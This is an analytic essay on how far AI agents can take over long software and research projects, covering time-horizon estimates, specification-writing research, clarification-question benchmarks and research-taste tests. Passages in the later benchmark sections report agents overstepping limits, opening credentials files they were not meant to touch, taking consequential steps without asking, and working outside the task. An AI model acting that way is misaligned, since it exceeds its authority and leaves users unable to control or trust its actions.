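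Greenblatt distinguishes work that an agent can check itself, work that only its developers can check, and work that even developers find hard to check. A mathematics question whose answer key the developers keep is an example of the second kind. They can train an agent on it, but the agent has no key when it meets a similar question at work. Greenblatt's impression is that agents do much worse when they cannot check their own work, and that the further loss when developers cannot check it either is much smaller. If he is right, an agent's ability to correct its mistakes while working matters more than its practice in training, although Wei's law is only about training.

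He also asks how far a task needs new ideas, meaning ones not already on the internet. An agent can build many programs by adding and testing one feature at a time. Software that runs across many machines, or that depends on a clever algorithm, is harder to build this way. His boldest estimates therefore cover only software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

### Greenblatt's estimates and projects

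Greenblatt states his estimates in terms of the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half. It refers to the time a human expert would need, and the agent may finish far sooner.

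In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on its set of software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cautions that the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained too few long tasks.

Greenblatt estimated that horizons were around 20 times longer on easy-to-check tasks needing few new ideas than on METR's set, and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had earlier expected a factor of about 4. He put the horizon on these tasks, as of March 2026, between a month and several years, assuming the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. Multiplying the measured 12-hour horizon on METR's set by 20 gives six working weeks, which is within that range. The factor of 20 and the range are his judgements, based on his own projects and on work by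 others.

Gaps of this size can have other causes. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software and research tasks, and attributed the difference to weaknesses such as poor perception.

Greenblatt's largest projects were two pieces of software that he thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years. He wrote a program to direct the agents and left them to work almost entirely alone. He estimated that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free software of its type, and its code was low quality. He did not say what the projects were, so nobody else can check these judgements.

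He began by framing the problem, spending one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures of progress to use and which tools to build on. Three months of work is about 500 hours, so two hours is 0.4 per cent of the smallest amount the agents completed. If the guidance had been the only human work, under Amdahl's law the project could have gone up to 250 times as fast, compared with five times for the shop's search. He could also reuse much of the guidance on other projects. But the 0.4 per cent leaves out the time he spent building his system, judging the results and reminding the agents of their priorities when they stopped too early. He thought that 15 minutes of tips from a person every day or so would have improved the work considerably.

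Another of his projects is harder to reconcile with the view that checkability decides everything. He asked the agents to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. Checking the results was easy and took few resources, yet the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how long to spend on each. Choosing what to investigate is a small-scale version of framing, and it held the agents back even though they could score every attempt.

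Security work supports the view better. Looking for flaws in someone else's program is a form of verification, and Greenblatt found agents quite good at it. An agent can check its own findings, because breaking into the program proves that the flaw exists. Greenblatt attributes part of this success to the models' extensive knowledge of security.

He also tried to automate research on AI safety. The agents could complete straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. They made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by making them work more thoroughly, which meant doing more low-value tasks. He found that their judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that judgement comes mainly from the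 first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He guesses that progress in the first phase is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

These limits matter because much valuable work is outside the category where agents do best. At AI companies, a fast version of an experiment written from a precise description is easier to check than the decision about which experiment to run, and checking a change to a full-sized training run can be very expensive. Greenblatt thought that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside these companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's set. Combined with his factor of 20, this implies that time horizons in the best case are 40 to 60 times longer than on an ordinary task at the same company.

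### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the time horizon at 50 per cent reliability would be "years to decades" on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected it to be much shorter at 90 per cent reliability, more like hours or days. If so, an agent could finish half of the projects that take a person several years and still fail one in ten of those that take a day.

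MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, comes closest to testing this view. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a working copy that it can run any number of times. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on an Epoch AI podcast that because the specification is so precise, the agents more or less know how far they have got, so they can keep going.

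The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a 'toolkit for biologists' of about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though Adamczewski stresses that the benchmark's human times are guesses. The models' training data probably included some of the original programs. But the models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

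According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark in June, solving 56 per cent of tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30 per cent. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reported that every model failed the most complex tasks. The hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can do work that takes a person years.

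Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on METR's updated set that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If Greenblatt's factor of 20 still holds, a 40-hour horizon on the general set implies 800 hours on his favourable tasks, or about five months of work. A two-year horizon would need a factor of 100. The calculation is rough because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to the set he used for comparison.

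The evidence at the start of December 2026 therefore fits a horizon of several months better than one of decades. It neither confirms nor rules out the lower end of his forecast. Recent forecasters have more often guessed too low than too high. In January, for example, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year, and models have already passed that.

His observation about judgement has held up better than his more dramatic number. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

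### Easy to check or easy to split up

A reply to Greenblatt's post questioned whether checkability was the main cause of these long horizons. Most large projects would fail if each person worked on them for only a few days and then left, even with an unlimited supply of people. But someone rebuilding a program can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the problem and confirm that everything else still works. The next person can do the same without knowing much about the project. Measured by how long each person would need to stay, the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week, even on a project that would take one person a year.

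The reply adds that such a team would make many mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover and would write code that is hard to maintain. Agents fail in much the same way. Searching for security flaws is also easy to split up, since different people can look in different places.

If this is right, agents should do less well on tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said his own system worked mostly by splitting up tasks. But he thought agents might become unusually good at working this way, because they can read a colleague's notes and take over a complicated project very quickly. An agent that could manage only a week of work at a time might then still accomplish a great deal.

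The two explanations overlap, because good tests are part of what makes a project easy to split up. A newcomer can safely change one part only if something will reveal any damage to the others. Researchers could test the explanations separately by giving agents tasks that are easy to split up or easy to check, but not both. Summarising 10,000 customer complaints, for example, is easy to split up, but it is hard to check whether the summaries are fair. A clever algorithm is easy to check, but the work of finding it is hard to share among a hundred newcomers. Greenblatt's attempt to improve well-optimised AI research resembles the search for an algorithm, and its slow progress favours the objection. But that task also needed new ideas, so the result doesn't show which property matters more.

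If checkability is the main cause, an employer should be able to delegate much more to agents by writing better tests. If divisibility matters as much, she will also have to break the work into pieces, which may not be possible for some projects.

### When poor attempts make a task look uncheckable

Some tasks may seem hard to check only because AI is still bad at them. In 2026 a researcher tested this by asking 12 models released over three years to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, with three attempts each. In the experiment, two AI debaters argue about a picture of a handwritten digit, one defending the true answer and the other a lie. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge that sees only six in all. A correct version needs a judge trained on such sparse pictures and debaters that search through possible continuations of the game to plan their moves.

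The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 went wrong almost immediately. GPT-3.5 correctly defined a program to recognise digits, but failed to train it on sparse pixels or made other basic mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo often left the difficult parts as empty placeholders. The model o1 was the first to build a genuine search and debate, in one of its three attempts. Later models made subtler errors, such as leaving out a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the two opponents pursued the same goal. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

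The number of requirements met, out of 14, rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, years before the models could reliably do the task. A pass/fail score would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, then a sudden leap. In 2023 the assignment would also have looked like a poor candidate for reinforcement learning, because the attempts were all so bad that their scores would barely have differed. Once models produced partly working versions, scoring them on the same 14 requirements could distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

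This is a reason for caution about tasks on which AI now seems to make no progress. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, but that verdict could not show whether the designs were getting closer to being useful.

But the experiment covers one task, and its answer had been public since 2018, so the researcher knew what a correct version looked like and could divide it into 14 parts. Someone assessing a new research proposal, or a new plan for the shop, has no finished version to work from. Two experts might write different lists of what to check, and a proposal could satisfy either list and still be a bad idea.

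## The view that problems are defined only in the course of the work

Liang's model assumes that people know what they want before the work starts, and Wei's advice to prepare a check in advance assumes much the same. An older view, from software and design research, is that people find out what they want partly by trying to produce it. If that is right, asking whether framing is harder to delegate than execution is partly a mistake, because anyone who delegates the execution also delegates some of the framing.

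The ten-hour job could go at most five times as fast once an agent took over its eight hours of execution. But suppose the programmer spends one of those eight hours, a few minutes at a time, working out what the customer would want in cases nobody foresaw. If people keep that hour, three hours of human work remain instead of two, and the job can go at most 3.3 times as fast. If the agent takes over all eight hours, the limit is still five, but the agent makes the decisions about the goal that would have taken the programmer an hour.

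### Specifications that change during implementation

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, argued that it is impossible in practice to finish a specification before writing any code, as many software engineers recommended around 1980. The limits of the available technology may force a change to the specification, and choices that come up during implementation may suggest additions.

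Their example was a machine that sorts packages. It reads each package's destination, then lets the package slide through pipes joined by two-way switches until it drops into a bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and two may end up too close together for a switch to move between them, so no program can meet the specification. Whoever wrote it has to permit some mistakes and decide where a stray package may go and whether the machine should report it, questions that did not arise when every package was supposed to reach the right bin.

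A good engineer might have foreseen the problem with the switches, but only by working through the implementation in her head, which is already part of doing the work.

Swartout and Balzer belonged to a group at the University of Southern California that wanted computers to help turn formal specifications into programs, so the conclusion was inconvenient for them. Feather (1984) summarized the group's work in *Specification and Transformation* and listed discoveries made during implementation among the reasons the process could not be fully automatic. Even experienced users of the group's specification language found errors more easily once a tool had paraphrased their specifications in English. Feather also recommended quickly building a crude version to check whether the specification matched what people had in mind.

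People who build AI agents now work in a similar way. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose clients describe a "pain point" and get a simple working product on the spot, usually without a written specification. Watching the agents run then reveals further requirements. Practitioners disagreed about whether writing an agent's prompt (its standing instructions) meant deciding requirements or making a technical adjustment.

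None of this shows that a person has to do the framing. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that an agent uses to direct the writing of the specification and the program together, one slice of the product at a time. The agent gives commands to the tool, which has both drafted and revised. The agent postpones any decision it would have to guess at until it reaches the slice that needs it. It directs both framing and execution, which alternate as Swartout and Balzer said they must.

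### Schön on setting the problem

Donald Schön studied architects, engineers, psychotherapists and managers at work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he criticised the idea that professionals mainly apply expert techniques to problems that others hand them. He argued that they also have to set the problem, by deciding what matters in a confusing situation and what would improve it. Matuschak, in notes on the book, presents this as a criticism of Herbert Simon, who treated design as a search for the best solution within given constraints. That is a little unfair to Simon's 1973 paper, in which the architect keeps discovering new requirements as he works.

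Schön's favourite examples came from architecture. In one, a designer sketches a building to fit the contours of its site and finds that the slope doesn't suit the building's shape. He decides that the site is "screwy" and that he should impose his own geometry on it. He has changed the problem, and he needed the sketch to see why he should. In the interview *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), Schön called such surprises "backtalk".

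Some problems are defined only after a product is on sale. 3M introduced Scotch Tape for mending books, but customers also used it to wrap packages, hang posters and set their hair, which 3M could hardly have included in the original specification. According to Schön, the company eventually built 20 or 30 businesses on variations of the product.

Another of Schön's cases suggests that people can learn from work that a machine does for them. Students at MIT used a program called Growltiger to draw a bridge, put a load on it and see how it bent. The results often surprised them, and they went back to equations they already knew but hadn't connected with real structures. The program did all the calculation, but the students drew each bridge themselves. They also learned how structures behave, which is easier to test than whether someone has found the right goal. Schön's cases show that people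 redefine problems as they work, but not how often they do so or how much they would lose by handing over the drawing.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed the same thing in people grading the output of AI models. They gave nine practitioners who had built products with language models up to 40 minutes each with EvalGen, a tool for creating automated checks.

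In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. It was told not to extract hashtags. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer, which participants could edit. Participants then marked answers as good or bad while EvalGen wrote several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with their marks.

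Participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but marking led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this only of most items.

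The rule about hashtags turned out to be ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same automated check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. Another participant who was unsure about the rule said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

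The hashtag case looks like learning, since the answers exposed a choice the instructions had left open. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because those participants may have lowered their standards to fit what a weak model could do, though they may instead have realised that their rule was too strict. Most participants also used a task the researchers had supplied, so they had less reason to know what they wanted than the shop manager has with her own website.

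Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would settle the criteria, because new outputs would keep raising new questions, as new cases do for courts. Their sessions were too short to test this, and later findings are mixed.

In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners use AI to score records such as essays, job applications and descriptions of patients. Most discovered their criteria gradually, because they struggled to take in the full range of the records. This supports the earlier finding, although some of the same researchers ran both studies and each participant again had less than an hour. As a possible remedy, the team built a system that compares the records with one another and proposes criteria for people to edit, so the AI does part of the framing.

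A larger study found less drift in what people value. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance, and the weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. They apparently kept the same priorities but applied them inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first ratings. It seemed to pick better ideas the second time, but the improvement vanished after they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

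Criteria may settle fairly quickly when the purpose is narrow. *Elmes* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating AI in education, reports that educators typically stop revising their set-ups after two or three rounds. It gives no figures for this, so the evidence is weak.

### Instructions for an AI and for a colleague

If people learn what they want during the work, they should find it hard to write everything down beforehand. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to try. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers from the study team's own institution, all with extensive experience of AI agents. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a home renovation. They then spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes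 for an AI, in varying order.

The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Petridis and colleagues compare the descriptions for the colleague to a compass. These descriptions explained why the project mattered, suggested directions and left questions open, and some participants asked whether the colleague would be interested in a particular approach. The instructions for the AI were more prescriptive. All 16 participants specified what it should produce, sometimes down to a template or a sample dialogue. Half told it which sources to use. Many told it when to stop and report, because they expected it to "steamroll" ahead.

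One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to work out that the project needed something simpler. Another felt intimidated because her list of instructions seemed final, so she added points where the AI had to wait for her approval.

No agent carried out any of the projects, so the study shows what people expected of AI rather than what it would have done. The participants had in mind models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, so their instructions might be shorter today. But whatever the model, people often lack a clear picture of what they want when a project begins, as one participant observed, and that is when these participants wrote their most detailed instructions. Schön assumed that competent practitioners usually know more than they can say.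 If so, even a manager with a clear picture would leave things out.

### What people lose and gain by delegating the work

Delegating execution could therefore make people worse at framing. Suppose a programmer is building the faster search and notices that the existing one ranks products by last month's sales. He asks the manager whether that makes sense in October, and she realizes that winter coats would rank too low. An agent might keep the old rule without mentioning it, and she would learn of the problem only when she looked at the results, or not at all.

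An essay published by O'Reilly argues that slow implementation used to reveal such questions. Reviewers noticed odd cases, testers found situations nobody had described, and senior engineers explained requirements that existed only in their heads. With agents, a team can turn a vague idea into a plausible product before agreeing on what the product should do.

The manager never wrote the code but learned from the people who did, so an agent that asked good questions could replace part of what she loses. How much people lose is unknown, because these studies did not compare people who took part in a project with people who saw only the result. Researchers could ask both groups to rewrite the specification afterwards and have independent judges compare the versions.

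Cheap execution also helps because people can react to many drafts instead of imagining one finished product. Petridis and colleagues propose, but have not built or tested, an agent that begins a long project with a rough draft, such as an outline of the whole or one finished paragraph, and then does a small trial run from start to finish. One of their participants imagined having AI carry out ten projects and choosing among them afterwards, whereas a human team would have to narrow the list to one first. He worked at a company where employees rarely see the cost of computing, but that cost is falling.

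A rough calculation shows why this could help. Suppose ten things matter to the shop manager that she hasn't thought to mention, and each draft has a 30 per cent chance of reminding her of each of them. One draft reminds her of three on average, five of about eight, and ten of nearly all. At 20 minutes each, ten drafts take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. She could not have asked for ten versions when a programmer needed 32 hours to build each one.

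The calculation assumes that the drafts differ in useful ways. If they all come from one model and all ignore the season, she is no more likely to think of the coats after the tenth draft than after the first. Some problems also appear only in use, as 3M's experience shows, and no number of drafts will replace a two-week trial with customers. Someone who looks at many mediocre drafts may also come to accept mediocre work, as with the people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns.

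The manager also has to think about the drafts she sees. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that software projects went well both when teams wrote a specification first and when they built a prototype first. They suggested that both methods work because the final implementation is then the second time people think the problem through carefully. If so, ten drafts that the manager skims may help her less than one that she studies.

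### Specifications that are complete from the start

Some projects have goals that are known from the start. If a company wants to replace an old program with one that behaves identically, the old program's behavior defines nearly everything the new one should do. The tasks in MirrorCode are of this kind.

*SpecFirst* (2026) shows how an agent can write the specification in such cases. Before coding begins, the agent runs the existing program on many inputs, finds behaviour that the documentation omits and records it in a file. A second agent then writes the new program from that file and checks the original if something is still unclear. The agents discover the specification by experiment, much as Schön's designer learned from his sketches, but the original program's behaviour stays the same throughout, whereas a client may change her mind when she sees the result.

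A new program can have a fairly complete specification too. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) uses a 926-word specification for a programming agent and recommends testing a specification by giving it to two engineers or two AI models separately. Wherever their programs behave differently, the specification is ambiguous. The test takes little effort, but it can miss a gap because two models may fill it with the same guess. It also cannot show that anyone wants the program, since both versions of the shop's search might behave identically and still list the coats far down the results.

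How much to specify in advance therefore depends on the job. The O'Reilly essay recommends detailed specifications with automated tests for predictable work, such as moving data from one format to another. For exploratory work, it recommends setting limits instead of outcomes: what must not happen, what evidence the agent must supply, and which decisions a person will make. The manager could safely write a full specification for moving the search to a new server, but to make the search faster, she would do better to ask for a few versions first.

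## Can AI complete a task description and choose a worthwhile problem?

To frame the search project for the shop manager, an agent would have to get the facts that only she knows, such as the need to sell winter coats this month. It would also have to judge whether a faster search is worth having, since customers may be leaving because of the delivery charges. Agents now recover much of the missing information when told to ask for it, but they often fail to notice a gap by themselves. It is harder to assess how well they choose problems, because nobody has a good set of correct answers to compare their choices with.

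### Tests with details removed

An agent can fill many gaps in a task description without help, for example by searching the code for the right file or checking last October's sales to see that coats sold well. But it can't look up a decision that the owner never recorded. To measure how agents deal with such gaps, researchers remove details from tasks that agents can usually do. They then compare success under three conditions: with all the details, with details missing and no chance to ask, and with details missing but questions allowed. Failure without questions is weak evidence against an agent, since a person would have to guess too. It is more useful to compare how agents do when they can ask for the details with how they do when they have them from the start.

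*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software faults. GPT-4o shortened each report, often cutting code snippets and error messages, and then played the user, answering questions using only the full report. When instructed to ask questions about the shortened reports, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89 per cent as many faults as it had with the full reports. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, fixed 54 per cent as many as it had with the full reports.

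Agents did worse when they had to decide whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and shortened reports and told Claude Sonnet 4 that it could ask if anything was unclear. It asked nothing about 44 per cent of the shortened reports. When they told it that questions were critical to success, that share fell to 18 per cent, and it asked needless questions about only 3 per cent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when it had a choice, although it asked roughly six questions per report when it had to.

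In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks that require several software tools. They picked tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in at least one of three attempts, so its success rate with all the details was 100 per cent by design. When details were removed, it completed 47 per cent of the tasks, or 78 per cent if it could ask questions. How often agents asked depended on what the researchers told them about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was described as waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. It also completed less of the work correctly for the executive.

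In both of these tests, an agent could in principle spot the gap by reading the request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps in each task, most of which become apparent only during the work. For example, an agent asked to count "quick pit stops" in a database finds that nothing there defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the details and 39 per cent when it had to decide what to ask. Its questions covered 61 per cent of the gaps, but only 11 per cent when it could read the task description and not open the database. This supports the view that much of a specification emerges only once the work has started.

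The drop from 91 to 39 per cent overstates how poorly it asked questions, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61 per cent of the time finds all four in $0.61^4$, or about 14 per cent, of its attempts. Trinh and colleagues allowed three attempts at each task and required only one to succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one finds all four gaps is about 36 per cent, close to the observed 39 per cent.

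*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask an AI client as many questions as it needed, then had to write the software without further help. The researchers told the agents to ask about critical details, so *SWE-Clar* measures how well they ask rather than whether they notice the need to ask. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks.

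| Test and model | All details | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Trinh and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6, database tasks | 91% | 5% or less | 39% |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% |

Asking questions recovered roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the success lost when details were missing. The design of the tests explains much of why success was so low without questions. Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that models could often complete without asking. In SWE-Clar, the tests start each program in a fixed way, so an agent that could not ask how the client would run the program might build something sensible and still fail.

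Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking about real gaps in the instructions and penalised it for irrelevant questions. The model then completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of work to another. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask questions did so for 86 per cent of vague instructions.

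These tests compare agents with themselves, and people miss things too. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 31 per cent of the requirements missing from the client's first request came out only after the first quarter of the conversation. To know whether 67 jobs out of 100 is a poor score, we would need results from experienced freelancers who get the same vague requests and must also ask all their questions before starting.

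### Rules that nobody mentioned

Some gaps in a task description stop an agent from working and others don't. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 computer tasks that left out the goal, the necessary background or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. They ran more than 20,000 attempts, using five models in four kinds of agent software, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

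With all the details, agents finished the task and obeyed the rules 76.5 per cent of the time. Without a goal, they did both 12.5 per cent of the time, mostly because they did not finish. Without the rules, they finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than with all the details, but broke a rule every time. For example, an agent might set a folder's permissions correctly but open a credentials file that it should have left alone.

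A success rate of zero is a harsh measure, because the agents could not knowingly obey rules they had not been given, and the researchers had put forbidden tools within their reach. But a careful new employee who found the credentials would probably ask before opening them, and the agents seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent on the tasks without a goal, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent on the tasks without the rules.

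This is likely because an agent can't get far without a goal, but it can finish without knowing a rule and see no sign that something is wrong. An agent that didn't know which of the shop manager's websites to speed up would probably ask her, but one that had made the search fast by showing last night's stock figures would be less likely to raise the problem.

### Ordinary requests and users' complaints

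Researchers who deliberately delete details from requests learn little about how often ordinary requests lack them. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 44 people, including retired people with little money and managers working to a deadline. Each asked in their own words for jobs such as ordering food or sending an email. Nine agents met 69 per cent of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44 per cent when given these reworded requests.

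Requirements that the user never raised explained the whole loss in only 17 per cent of the cases where the score fell. In 60 per cent, the user had raised the requirement and the agent had acted on it but got it wrong. In another 11 per cent, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to, for example to review a draft, and the scoring program counted this as a failure.

Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not help either. It met 42 per cent of the requirements, compared with 43 per cent without that rule. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. These users were simulated, and real users may leave out more. The researchers cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start.

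User complaints suggest that agents fail to ask when they should more often than they ask unnecessarily. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a job in a way the user had not expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types. Users reported 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have proceeded. Another 498 cases involved agents doing work outside the task.

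Other complaints were more common. In about 15 per cent of the reported failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13 per cent it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 12 per cent it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Many of these users had said what they wanted and the agent did something else, so better questions would not have helped them much.

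People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares do not show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues therefore described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had met. Their answers were unrelated to the Reddit ranking. The participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale. They considered acting without asking more serious and harder to notice than most failures.

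Participants who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing their instructions. So if an agent doesn't ask clarifying questions, its user has to write more of the specification herself, which is work she might have hoped to delegate.

### Picking the better research proposal

Even if the manager has told the agent everything she knows, someone still has to decide whether to spend the next month on search, delivery charges or something she hasn't thought of. Researchers make such choices all the time, and Greenblatt found that his agents' judgement lagged behind their other skills.

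*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, when one researcher was strongly confident in a preference, another agreed with it 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time.

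The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. Its agreement rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60 per cent at the highest.

Fable 5 got 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions right. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals responded to the same question, and models put too much weight on how well each one answered it, although the scoring guide they were given advised against this. Their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. The researchers were judging whether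 the work was worth doing, while the models were partly judging whether it did what someone had requested. An agent with the same habit would choose the best way to speed up the search without mentioning the delivery charges.

A high score on this test would also be limited evidence of good judgement, because the researchers' preferences are the answer key. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The test can therefore show that AI chooses worse than people, or about as well, but not that it chooses better.

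### Learning from journals' decisions

A model can beat experts at judging research pitches when the answer key is the tier of journal that published the work. In a March 2026 study, researchers trained AI models on publication records from eight social sciences to predict, from a short pitch, which of four journal tiers had published the research. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

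In management research, where people also took the test, a majority vote of 48 expert gatekeepers was right 41.6 per cent of the time, and 11 leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 per cent. A small model trained on the field's record reached 59.2 per cent. It was also more confident when it was right, so an editor could rely on its most confident predictions and review the rest herself.

This is good evidence that AI can learn some of what researchers call taste, and that general-purpose models may do badly on such tests partly because they lack the right training. But a journal's tier reflects the judgment of editors and reviewers, who make mistakes and follow fashions. A model trained to predict their decisions would probably reject the same good ideas they did. The model also judged only pitches that someone else had already thought of.

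### Nine agents and one score

Experiments can take the place of opinion when a problem has a score that everyone accepts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a problem of this kind to a team of agents at Anthropic. The problem is how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, which one can write as

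$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after the weak model has taught it, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 per cent, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

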